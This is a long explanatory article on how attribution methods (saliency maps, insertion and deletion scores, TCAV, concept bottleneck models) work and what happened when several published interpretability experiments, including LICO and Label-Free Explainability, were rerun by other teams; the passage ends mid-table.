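# Reproducibility of Interpretability Results: What Happens When Published Attribution Experiments Are Rerun

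## What attribution methods do and what it means to rerun an experiment

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how models arrive at their outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple numerical units. A network often has many millions of learned weights, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them directly. An attribution method assigns shares of a model's prediction to parts of the input or to human-understandable concepts. For example, when an image classifier reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used such a method to trace the prediction to a black sheep in the flock.

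Papers in this field typically report that one method explains a model better than another, or describe something found in a particular model using a method. Other researchers sometimes rerun those experiments, and they often confirm only part of what the original paper reported. This can happen even when neither team made an error. To judge such a disagreement, readers need to know what the methods compute and which parts of the experiment the second team changed.

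### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an attribution in the form of an image, with a score for each pixel or region. The simplest kind uses the plain gradient. A classifier computes a score for every class it can predict, and the gradient gives the rate at which the score for a class such as "dog" would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the absolute value of that rate as the pixel's saliency.

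Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which works further inside the network. Convolutional networks, a common type of image model, produce feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map in a late layer and uses that average as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells for two of the networks in the paper.

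RISE uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It applies thousands of random masks to the image, each dimming different parts, and records the class probability for each masked version. Each pixel's score is roughly the average probability over the versions in which that pixel stayed visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

A gradient map shows how a model's output responds to tiny changes in single pixels, while a RISE map shows how it responds when whole patches are hidden. The two maps can therefore differ for the same photograph even when both are computed correctly.

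### Insertion and deletion scores

To compare saliency maps, Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that use only the model. The deletion score starts from the full image and removes pixels from most to least salient while tracking the class probability. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. The insertion score starts from an empty or blurred canvas and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Both scores lie between 0 and 1.

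In an invented example, a classifier labels an image of four pixels, A to D, as "cat" with probability 0.90. A saliency map ranks the pixels in the order A, B, C, D.

| Pixels removed or restored so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: probability of "cat" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Insertion: probability of "cat" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.675 |

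Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the deletion area is 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.325. Each number in the brackets is the average of two neighbouring probabilities. A map with the opposite ranking, D first and A last, would swap the two scores to 0.675 on deletion and 0.325 on insertion, both worse.

The scores also depend on choices unrelated to the map. Suppose insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image, on which the classifier already gives "cat" a probability of 0.30. With everything else unchanged, the insertion score rises from 0.675 to 0.70. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion because sharp-edged patches on a plain canvas can mislead a classifier (an oval patch may look like a balloon). They noted that blurring raised the scores of all methods. For deletion, they filled the gaps with a constant value because a good classifier can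 often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) reports that some studies instead stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, so two papers that both report a "deletion score" may have measured different quantities. The deletion and insertion scores can also favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharply concentrated maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion.

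The margins between methods are often small. On ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 against 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and an insertion score of 0.727 against 0.677. Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE three times on this network and found standard deviations below 0.001. Because they used a pretrained network, those deviations measure only the variation from RISE's random masks and don't include any variation from retraining the network.

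### Concept activation vectors and concept bottlenecks

Many questions about a classifier are hard to answer in terms of individual pixels, such as whether stripes matter to how it recognizes zebras across all zebra photographs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a four-step method for answering such questions, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

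1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random images.
2. Feed both sets to the trained network and record the activations, that is, the outputs of the units in one chosen layer. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.
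3. For each image *x* of the class under study, compute the directional derivative: the rate at which the class score changes when the layer's activations move a little along the CAV.
4. Count the images for which this rate is positive and divide by the number of images. The result is the TCAV score.

With *a(x)* for the activations, *h* for the function that turns them into the class score and *v* for the CAV, the formulas are

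$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in the class with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of } x \text{ in the class}}$$

Suppose a layer has two units and the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). A zebra photograph with gradient (2, −1) has a derivative of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 along the CAV, so it counts as positive. One with gradient (1, −1) has a derivative of −0.2, so it does not. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs are positive, the TCAV score is 0.80. The score uses only the sign of the derivative, so an image on which stripes barely matter counts as much as one on which they decide the outcome. A score of 0.80 therefore does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction.

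A linear classifier will find some boundary even between two sets of random images, so a meaningless concept still yields a CAV and a score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues fitted the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time, because the vector changes with the batch. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5, the value at which the concept raises the class score as often as it lowers it.

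Unlike TCAV, which examines a network after training, a concept bottleneck model has human-specified concepts built in. One part of the model predicts the concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the final label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models for knee X-rays, with 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and for bird photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The training data must include labels for the concepts as well as the final answer, but a user can then correct a concept at test time, for example by marking a bone spur as absent, and see how the prediction changes.

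When Koh and colleagues trained both parts of a concept bottleneck model together, it misclassified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, but did slightly better than the ordinary network on the X-rays. The concepts in such models may not mean what their names suggest. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied attribution methods to them and concluded that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

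### What a second team can keep or change

A rerun is any attempt to repeat a published experiment. By choice or necessity, the second team keeps or changes each of six elements: the code, the data, the trained model, the random seed (the number that determines random choices such as a network's starting weights), the metric and, in studies with people, the participants. Reruns fall into three broad kinds, depending on how these elements are handled.

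| | Re-execution | Re-implementation | Repetition under new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Original | New, written from the paper's description | Either |
| Data | Original | Original where available | Often new |
| Trained model | Original, or retrained with the original code | Original if public, otherwise retrained | Often another network |
| Random seed | Original or new | Usually new | New |
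| Metric | Original code | Rewritten from its definition | Original or another |
| Participants | Original responses, analysed again | Original responses, analysed again | New people |

Reruns often combine original and new code. A team may reuse the original code for the attribution method but write its own evaluation code because the original evaluation code was not released.

Re-executing an experiment is often difficult. According to Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos (2022), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging*, an exact match requires the same data and code, training and test split, random seeds, software versions and even graphics processor model. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite an attempt just to run the code of 601 papers on computer systems. The attempt succeeded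 for 32.3% of the papers when time was short and nobody could ask the authors, and for 54.0% with ample time and the authors' help.

Often there is no code to run. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019) found that about 37% of the computer vision papers in a sample from around 2018 had released their code. The alternative is re-implementation. Desai and colleagues cite one large effort in which a researcher reproduced 63.5% of 255 papers without using the original code. That figure is not comparable to the earlier success rate, which measures only whether programs ran.

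Researchers disagree about which kind of rerun is worth more. Some critics regard exact repetition as wasted effort that could at most expose fraud. Colliot and colleagues reply that honest errors are far more common than fraud and that shared code and data make them easier to find, for example when information from the training set has leaked into the test set. Re-implementation is a stronger check in one respect, because new code is less likely to repeat a programming mistake in the original. But when the results differ, the cause can be hard to find. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) recounts an argument by the statistician David Donoho and his co-authors that nobody can explain such a discrepancy unless both teams have made their code and data available for a detailed comparison.

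Desai and colleagues go further and rank the kinds of rerun. They say that when results conflict, those from reruns that changed more should generally take precedence. This rule is hard to accept for attribution experiments, because a new network or dataset may change the correct answer along with the conditions.

### Reproducible, replicable and three levels of agreement

The usual terms do little to distinguish these cases. Barba sorted several dozen publications into those that use "reproduce" and "replicate" interchangeably, those that reserve "reproduce" for the original data and code and "replicate" for a new study, and those that do the reverse. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, belonged to the last group until 2020, when it swapped the two definitions (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A "Results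 Replicated" badge from early 2020 therefore means that another team obtained the result with the original materials, while the same badge a year later means that the team built its own. The new usage is close to that of the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), but *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* still describes contradictory definitions.

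McDermott and colleagues proposed a more useful division for machine learning, based on how similar the conditions of the two studies are. Technical replicability means that the same code and data yield the same numbers. Statistical replicability means that the result holds when only chance elements change, such as the random seeds or the split between training and test data. Conceptual replicability means that the result holds under any conditions that fit the description of the claimed effect.

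Suppose a paper claims that RISE beats Grad-CAM on the deletion metric. At the technical level, running the original code on the original images and trained network should return the published scores. At the statistical level, the ranking should hold when the model is retrained from a different random seed or tested on another random sample of photographs. At the conceptual level, the test depends on the scope of the claim. If the claim is about image classifiers in general, the ranking should hold for other architectures and datasets, but a failure elsewhere would not count against a claim about one network. McDermott and colleagues note that broad claims are harder to replicate in this conceptual sense.

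A re-implementation cannot reasonably aim at the technical level. Colliot and colleagues call it "delusional" to expect exactly the same results when code is rebuilt from a paper's text. At most, one can expect the two sets of results to be statistically compatible. Checking this requires a rule for how close is close enough and an estimate of how much the original result varies by chance. Only about 17% of the computer-vision papers sampled by McDermott and colleagues gave such an estimate.

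### The missing answer key

Two teams that disagree about a classifier's accuracy can check its predictions against the labelled test images. Attribution experiments usually have no such check, because nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network's prediction. If the original map highlights a dog's ears and the rerun highlights its collar, either may be right. Agreement doesn't prove a result correct either, because two teams that use the same unsuitable concept images can get the same TCAV score for a CAV that represents nothing.

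Attribution maps can also be scored against human judgement. In one common test, the pointing game, a saliency map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that such a test measures agreement with people. If a network recognises cows by the grass they stand on, a map that correctly highlights the grass would fail. Insertion and deletion scores avoid this problem, but they depend on the choices of canvas and stopping point described above, and their altered images may be unlike anything the network was trained on.

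Researchers can sometimes construct a case in which they know roughly what the answer should be. Kim and colleagues took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, printed a caption on each, and trained four networks on versions of the data in which the captions were wrong at different rates. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. The better a network did, the more it was taken to rely on the picture rather than the caption. TCAV scores closely followed this benchmark for cabs and cucumbers, the two classes whose results the paper plots. Saliency maps did much worse when people had to interpret them. The 50 online workers who saw the maps identified the more important of the two cues 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues rightly call the ground truth approximate. Good accuracy without captions shows that a network can classify from the picture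 alone, but it is weaker evidence of what the network relied on when a caption was there.

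## Reruns of published saliency experiments

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a trained network, so a team that reruns a saliency experiment can only check whether it gets the published scores, rankings and pictures. Reruns of three papers had very different results. Two teams failed to find the gains claimed for LICO, a training method. Another team reproduced the numbers in a paper on contrastive explanations but not its heatmaps. Several teams reran the experiments in a paper on networks trained without labels, and two of them drew different conclusions from similar discrepancies.

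### Two reruns of LICO

Lei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LICO*, proposed a way of training image classifiers so that existing attribution methods would produce better saliency maps. The name stands for "language-image consistency". During training, the text half of CLIP, a model that has learned to relate captions to images, encodes a short prompt for each class. The prompt consists of the class name preceded by several learned tokens (units of text). Two penalties then pull the classifier's internal features towards the encoded prompts. After training, the user discards the text encoder and keeps an ordinary classifier. The quantity that training minimizes is

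$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + 10\,L_{\text{matching}} + L_{\text{transport}}$$

The matching penalty encourages two images to have similar features when their prompts are similar. The transport penalty pairs the feature maps of a single image with the tokens of its prompt so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Lei and colleagues claimed that LICO improved accuracy as well as insertion and deletion scores, and that the two penalties worked best together. They also claimed larger benefits for tasks with many classes or few training images.

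Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "LICO"*, kept the published training settings but had to write much of the code themselves. They trained networks with and without LICO on four datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which hold very small photographs in 10 and 100 classes; ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs; and Imagenette, a 10-class extract from ImageNet. They trained each model three times from different seeds, except on ImageNet, where they trained each model once, using all 1,000 classes but only 20% of the images.

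The table gives their overall scores, which are the insertion score minus the deletion score, multiplied by 100. In each cell, the ordinary network's score comes first and the LICO network's second. Grad-CAM++ is a later variant of Grad-CAM.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25.8 / 28.2 | 9.9 / 1.7 | 41.5 / 42.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.2 / 23.6 | 6.5 / 4.2 | 40.9 / 39.9 |
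| Imagenette | 54.1 / 49.0 | 23.3 / 21.0 | 34.7 / 34.5 |
| ImageNet (20%) | 27.3 / 20.4 | 22.4 / 18.8 | – |

The ordinary network did better in nine of the eleven comparisons. Both exceptions are on CIFAR-10, and one of them, LICO's small lead in RISE score, looks like chance. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment by the same team, LICO was slightly behind, with a RISE score of 34.0 against 35.7 for the ordinary network. The ordinary network's score differed by almost six points between the two experiments. Fletcher and colleagues give no standard deviations for these scores, so differences of a point or two in the table are weak evidence.

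Only the ImageNet row repeats a saliency comparison from the original paper, because Lei and colleagues used the CIFAR datasets only to measure accuracy. That row uses one training run per model. With Grad-CAM, LICO had a much worse insertion score (24.7 against 32.6) but a slightly better deletion score (4.4 against 5.3). A network that assigns lower probabilities to everything would produce the same pattern, regardless of its saliency maps.

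LICO did not improve accuracy either. With LICO, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 49.75% to 48.18% on the ImageNet subset. Most of these losses are too small, given how much the runs varied, to show that LICO does harm, but there is no sign of the claimed gain. The one large drop, from 28.5% to 18.6%, came when the team trained on only 2,500 CIFAR-100 images, a setting in which Lei and colleagues had reported a benefit. However, the ordinary network, which doesn't use LICO, also did much worse than in the original paper. Fletcher and colleagues suspect that the original team took a step for small datasets that their paper doesn't describe.

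The second team, Szewczyk, Bartak and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Languange-Image COnsistency"*, chose smaller datasets so that they could run several seeds: CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-S50, a 50-class subset with 64,431 training images and 752 validation images. To avoid selecting lucky runs, they fixed the seeds at 1, 2 and 3, though they trained the less important models only once. They also trained networks with each penalty alone. The results below are for ImageNet-S50, with standard deviations.

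| Training | Insertion minus deletion | Share of saliency inside the object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.484 ± 0.008 | 0.459 ± 0.002 | 82.2% ± 1.3 |
| Matching penalty only | 0.477 ± 0.011 | 0.427 ± 0.016 | 82.3% ± 0.5 |
| Transport penalty only | 0.447 ± 0.008 | 0.411 ± 0.004 | 81.9% ± 0.4 |
| LICO (both) | 0.443 ± 0.019 | 0.396 ± 0.014 | 81.6% ± 0.3 |

The accuracies are too close to tell apart, but LICO does clearly worse than ordinary training on both saliency measures. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 73.1%. The team also looked at randomly chosen maps and noticed that LICO's maps more often highlighted the extreme edges of the image.

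### The unbounded temperature

Both teams noticed a flaw in the published formula for the matching penalty. For image *i* in a training batch, the formula turns its distances *D* to the images in the batch into shares that add up to 1, and does the same for the prompts:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-D_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_s \exp(-D_{is}/\tau)}$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. The temperature τ controls how strongly the shares favour close neighbours, and Lei and colleagues let the network learn it without an upper limit.

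In an invented batch of three images, the first image's features are at distances 0, 1 and 2 from its own features and those of the other two images. Its prompt is at distances 0, 2 and 1 from the corresponding prompts. At τ = 1, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for the images and 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 for the prompts, and the penalty is about 0.155. At τ = 100, every share lies between 0.330 and 0.337, and the penalty is about 0.00003. The network can therefore remove nearly all of the penalty by raising τ, without bringing its image features any closer to the prompts.

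This flaw probably doesn't explain the failed reruns. Fletcher and colleagues compared a learned temperature with one fixed at 1 on CIFAR-10, and the fixed version did no better, scoring 28.7 against 30.1 with Grad-CAM and 31.4 against 34.0 with RISE. Szewczyk and colleagues bounded the temperature in all their LICO networks, as CLIP does, and still found no benefit.

### Scores for methods, used to judge models

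Szewczyk and colleagues also object to how the original paper used insertion and deletion scores. Petsiuk and colleagues designed the scores to compare attribution methods on the same network, but the LICO experiments apply the same attribution method to different networks. A better score could then mean that the new network loses confidence faster when pixels are removed, which is not obviously an improvement.

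To demonstrate the problem, Szewczyk and colleagues put a small red dot in the top left corner of every image of one class in ImageNet-S50 and trained a network on the result. The network learned to rely on the dot. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.129 over all classes but 0.026 for the class with the dot. The low score correctly reflects the quality of the saliency map, which highlights the dot, but not the quality of the network, which recognizes the class by an irrelevant mark.

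The objection also applies to the reruns. If insertion scores can't establish how interpretable a network is, a lower score in a rerun doesn't show that LICO makes the network less interpretable. The scores can still be used to check whether the published result replicates, because the original claim was about those scores. To address the broader question of interpretability, both teams added measures based on outlines that people had drawn around the objects.

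Fletcher and colleagues divided the overlap between map and outline by their combined area, and found 0.185 for ordinary networks and 0.141 for LICO over three runs. This measure gives a faint map a low value even when it sits on the right object. Szewczyk and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring the share of saliency that fell inside the outline, as reported in the table above. They also shifted and cropped the images to see whether the maps moved with them. LICO's maps were slightly less stable than those of ordinary networks on ImageNet-S50 (0.901 against 0.914, where 1 is perfect) and slightly more stable on CIFAR-100.

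The outline-based measures, like the pointing game, reward agreement with people, but Lei and colleagues had presented such agreement as one of LICO's benefits.

### What two smaller reruns establish

The two teams' results agree, even though the teams wrote their training code separately, used different network architectures and treated the temperature differently. A programming mistake by one team or an unlucky seed is therefore unlikely to explain both results.

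But the teams had a lot in common, so the second rerun doesn't make up for the limitations it shares with the first. Both teams were at the University of Amsterdam and started from the same paper and the same incomplete repository, so they could have missed the same undocumented step. Neither trained on all of ImageNet, and a network trained on fewer images or classes is a different network, whose maps may not improve even if the original's did.

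The evidence against the original claims is strongest for accuracy on CIFAR-100. Lei and colleagues reported a gain there, but both rerun teams trained on all or nearly all of the training images and found a small loss. For saliency scores on ImageNet, the reruns cast doubt on the original full-scale claim but don't refute it. Fletcher and colleagues similarly conclude only that the published paper and code are not enough to reproduce the results.

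### "Why Not Other Classes?"

Wang and Wang (2022), in *"Why Not Other Classes?"*, started from the observation that an ordinary saliency map can look much the same for two similar classes. A map for one species of sparrow may highlight the beak and so may the map for another species, which doesn't help a user who wants to know why the network chose the first. Their "weighted contrast" subtracts the maps of the competing classes:

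$$\phi^{t}_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^{t} - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\, \phi^{s}, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

Here φ is the ordinary map for a class, *t* is the class to explain and *p* is the probability that the network gives each class. Suppose a network gives three birds probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The two competitors have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A pixel that scores 2 for the first bird, 2 for the second and 1 for the third gets 2 − 1.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. This score is low because the pixel supports the main competitor as strongly as it supports the first bird.

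For most gradient-based methods there is a shortcut. A classifier converts its raw class scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and the usual saliency map follows the gradient of the raw score *y*. The gradient of the probability works out as

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1 - p_t)\Big[\nabla y_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla y_s\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the weighted contrast, so a user can get the contrastive map, up to a constant factor, by explaining the probability instead of the raw score.

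In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) reran the main experiments with their own code. In the first experiment, they used nine pretrained networks and nudged the pixels of ImageNet photographs in the direction given by each kind of map. As in the original, nudges based on the contrastive map raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy, while nudges based on the ordinary map raised the raw score. The exact numbers differed somewhat, probably because the rerun used newer versions of the pretrained networks than Wang and Wang did.

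For the second experiment, Eriksson and colleagues trained a network on a dataset of 200 bird species and selected images for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as favourable to a species, or everything except those it marked as unfavourable, and recorded how the probability divided between the top two species. Their results for Grad-CAM were:

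| | Top species, ordinary map | Top species, contrastive map | Second species, ordinary map | Second species, contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Only favourable regions kept | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Only unfavourable regions kept | 0.428 | 0.271 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The contrastive map highlighted regions with a larger effect in all four comparisons, and Eriksson and colleagues describe the values as very similar to the published ones. The pattern also held when they replaced the regions with zeros or average colours instead of blurring them.

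The heatmaps, however, had far larger negative areas in the rerun than in the original paper. The ordinary Grad-CAM maps also contradicted Wang and Wang's statement that ordinary methods give much larger positive areas than negative ones. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams turned numbers into colours differently, but the original paper doesn't describe that step. They also couldn't compare the heatmaps directly. They had to show different birds because, in their newly trained network, the birds pictured in the original paper no longer had a second species above the 0.1 threshold.

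It is debatable how much the successful part proves. Both experiments score a map by its effect on the class probability, and the contrastive map is by construction the map of that probability, which is why Eriksson and colleagues call the results "very expected". The rerun confirms that the mathematics works in practice, but this test is much easier to pass than the one LICO failed, because no formula guarantees that a penalty during training will improve saliency maps afterwards.

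Eriksson and colleagues also found that the advantage was limited. On images where the second species had a probability below 0.1, which Wang and Wang had left out, the favourable regions of the two maps had almost the same effect (0.981 for the ordinary map and 0.979 for the contrastive one). The method worked well with XGradCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, but most Grad-CAM maps for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, made no sense with or without the contrast.

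### Reruns of "Label-Free Explainability"

Attribution methods normally explain the score for a class, but many networks have no classes. An encoder, for example, compresses an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, for other programs to use. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) extended attribution to such networks. Its method computes the inner product of the original image's representation and an altered copy's representation, then applies an ordinary attribution method to the resulting number.

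To test the resulting maps, they masked the most important pixels and measured how far the representation moved. If a map is good, masking these pixels should move the representation further than masking the same number of random pixels. They also adapted methods that identify the training examples most relevant to a given representation.

*ReScience C* published four reruns of *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* in its July 2023 issue, by Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), Papp, Wagenbach and colleagues (2023) and Garcarz, Giorkatzi and colleagues (2023). Papp and colleagues, in *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*, checked the code against the paper, ran all the experiments and judged the results reproducible. The reports by Pariza and colleagues (*[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free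 Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*) and Langezaal and colleagues (*[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*) are useful to compare because both teams used the original code with only small repairs, such as adding a missing import.

Many of their results match closely. One experiment trained networks on handwritten digits for four different tasks, such as removing noise or filling in gaps, and measured how well the saliency maps for different tasks correlated. Using the original attribution method, Pariza and colleagues found correlations between 0.32 and 0.44, and Langezaal and colleagues found 0.30 to 0.45. Their values differ by no more than 0.02 for each of the six pairs of tasks. Both teams also confirmed the result of the masking test on handwritten digits and heartbeat recordings.

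On CIFAR-10, however, both teams got curves unlike the published ones. Pariza and colleagues found that masking the supposedly important pixels moved the representation no further than masking random ones, and they rated the claim partially reproducible. Langezaal and colleagues reported that two of the three attribution methods still beat random masking, and they counted the claim as confirmed. That verdict seems too generous, because their own account of an email exchange with the original authors says that only one method really matched the paper.

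Crabbé and van der Schaar suggested to both teams that the CIFAR-10 network had ended up with different weights, perhaps because its initial weights were different. Neither team tested this. If the explanation is right, running the original code on the original data may not reproduce the original result, and the published curve describes one trained network rather than the method in general.

The last claim concerned variational autoencoders, encoders whose training can encourage each number in the representation to capture a separate property of the image, such as size or position. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that stronger encouragement did not make the saliency maps of the different numbers more distinct. Both teams agreed, although their detailed results were unstable. The two teams picked different types of autoencoder as the one with the least overlap between maps on both datasets,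 and Langezaal and colleagues noted that their choice also differed from the original. Crabbé and van der Schaar replied that these models are extremely unstable from one run to the next. Such noise does not easily count against the claim that no consistent relationship exists, since noisy results are to be expected if the claim is true.

Pariza and colleagues did make the claim fail by adding a training penalty that encouraged smooth saliency maps. The maps became more distinct as they strengthened the penalty. When they masked important pixels only partly instead of blacking them out, none of the expected trends appeared on the handwritten digits. Both findings show how much the original experiment's conclusions depend on how the model is trained and how pixels are masked, though neither contradicts the experiment itself.

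### Missing code and misreported settings

For each of the three papers, the second teams found at least one difference between the printed description and the code or the authors' later account.

| Paper | Printed description | Code or authors' account |
|---|---|---|
| *LICO* | Feature maps matched to the individual tokens of a prompt | One vector for the whole prompt |
| *LICO* | Learned tokens shared by all classes | Separate learned tokens for each class |
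| *LICO* | Shares computed from negated distances, so near pairs count most | Distances not negated |
| *"Why Not Other Classes?"* | Limit of 0.001 on the change to a pixel | Limit of 0.003 |
| *"Why Not Other Classes?"* | A network called VGG-16 | VGG-16 with batch normalization, an added rescaling step |
| *Label-Free Explainability* | 20 training runs for each autoencoder setting | 5 training runs |

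"Why Not Other Classes?" printed the wrong limit on how far each pixel could be nudged. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the printed limit allows a pixel at 0.500 to move between 0.499 and 0.501, while the limit actually used allows it to move between 0.497 and 0.503. The printed equation for the nudges also had errors in its indices and in the step that keeps each pixel within the limit. Eriksson and colleagues learned the correct limit by contacting Wang and Wang. A team using the printed limit would have measured the effect of much smaller nudges, and might have blamed the method when its results didn't match the published ones.

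The teams that reran LICO had to work from incomplete code. According to Szewczyk and colleagues, the public repository was empty until 12 January 2024, months after the paper appeared. Fletcher and colleagues say that some code arrived only after they asked about it, and that their further emails over more than four weeks went unanswered. The repository still lacked the training loop and a complete version of the matching penalty. The paper also omitted the depth and width of the networks used on CIFAR, so Fletcher and colleagues took these values from related papers.

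They consider the single vector per prompt the most serious mismatch. The transport penalty is supposed to work out which feature map belongs with which token, but a single vector leaves nothing to work out. They tried the released penalty and then wrote their own from the paper's description, but neither produced the published gains.

The experiments with separate penalties also point to the transport penalty. In the rerun by Szewczyk and colleagues, it accounts for most of the drop in insertion and deletion scores. Fletcher and colleagues found that using it alone lowered accuracy on Imagenette from 87.3% to 83.8%, while the matching penalty alone gave 88.0%. These accuracy results roughly agree with the original paper, which also reported a loss from the transport penalty alone. However, they could not reproduce the reported gain from combining the two. Either the combination doesn't work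 as claimed or it depends on a detail missing from both the paper and the repository, and only the original training code could settle which.

Szewczyk and colleagues found a further weakness in the design described in the paper. CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, and the learned tokens come before the class name, so their encoded form is identical for every class. When they gave each class its own learned tokens, the share of saliency inside the object rose from 0.396 to 0.418, still below the 0.459 from ordinary training, and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 81.9%. The released code also had separate tokens for each class, so the original results may come from this version.

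The discrepancy in the number of autoencoder runs matters less for the verdict, but it affects the precision of any comparison. An average over 5 runs has twice the standard error of an average over 20. Langezaal and colleagues used 5 to save time, and they considered their own plots too uncertain to support a specific conclusion.

Reruns can contain reporting errors too. Fletcher and colleagues name ResNet-18 as their ImageNet network in the text but ResNet-50 in the caption to their accuracy results. They also report an overall Grad-CAM score of 26.2 for the ordinary network on CIFAR-100, but the insertion and deletion scores used to calculate it, 44.0 and 19.2, differ by 24.8. Correcting this reduces LICO's deficit on that dataset from 2.6 points to 1.2.

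## Reruns of published concept-based experiments

Concept bottleneck models are supposed to make their predictions through concepts that people can name. Two teams reran experiments from papers on these models. Both found that the basic method worked, but they had less success reproducing the claims about the concepts. One team could not improve a model by removing a misleading concept, and the other found that many concepts did not match their names.

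### Post-hoc concept bottlenecks

Few datasets have the concept labels needed to train an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead converted networks that were already trained. They kept the part of the network that turns an image *x* into a list of numbers *f(x)*, called an embedding. For each concept they fitted a CAV, *c*, from 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. The image's score for concept *i* is then

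$$\text{score}_i(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

A linear classifier predicts the class from these scores, and its weights serve as the explanation. For the class "rose", for example, the concepts with the largest weights included flower, thorns and red. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a hybrid version, in which a second linear classifier takes the whole embedding as input and corrects the errors of the first.

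*Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* makes three claims: converting a trained network into a concept bottleneck model preserves its performance, the conversion does not require labelled concept images, and users can correct the whole model by editing its concept weights. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested all three. They report that the first two were "generally reproduced" and the third was not.

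### Performance with and without labelled concepts

The original tests of the first two claims used six datasets, including CUB (bird photographs), COCO-Stuff (everyday scenes), and HAM10000 and ISIC (skin lesions). The measure differs between datasets, but 1 is always the best score.

| Dataset | Original network | Bottleneck, labelled concepts | Hybrid, labelled concepts | Bottleneck, CLIP concepts | Hybrid, CLIP concepts |
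|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.755 | 0.769 |
| CUB | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 | – | – |
| HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 | – | – |
| ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 | – | – |

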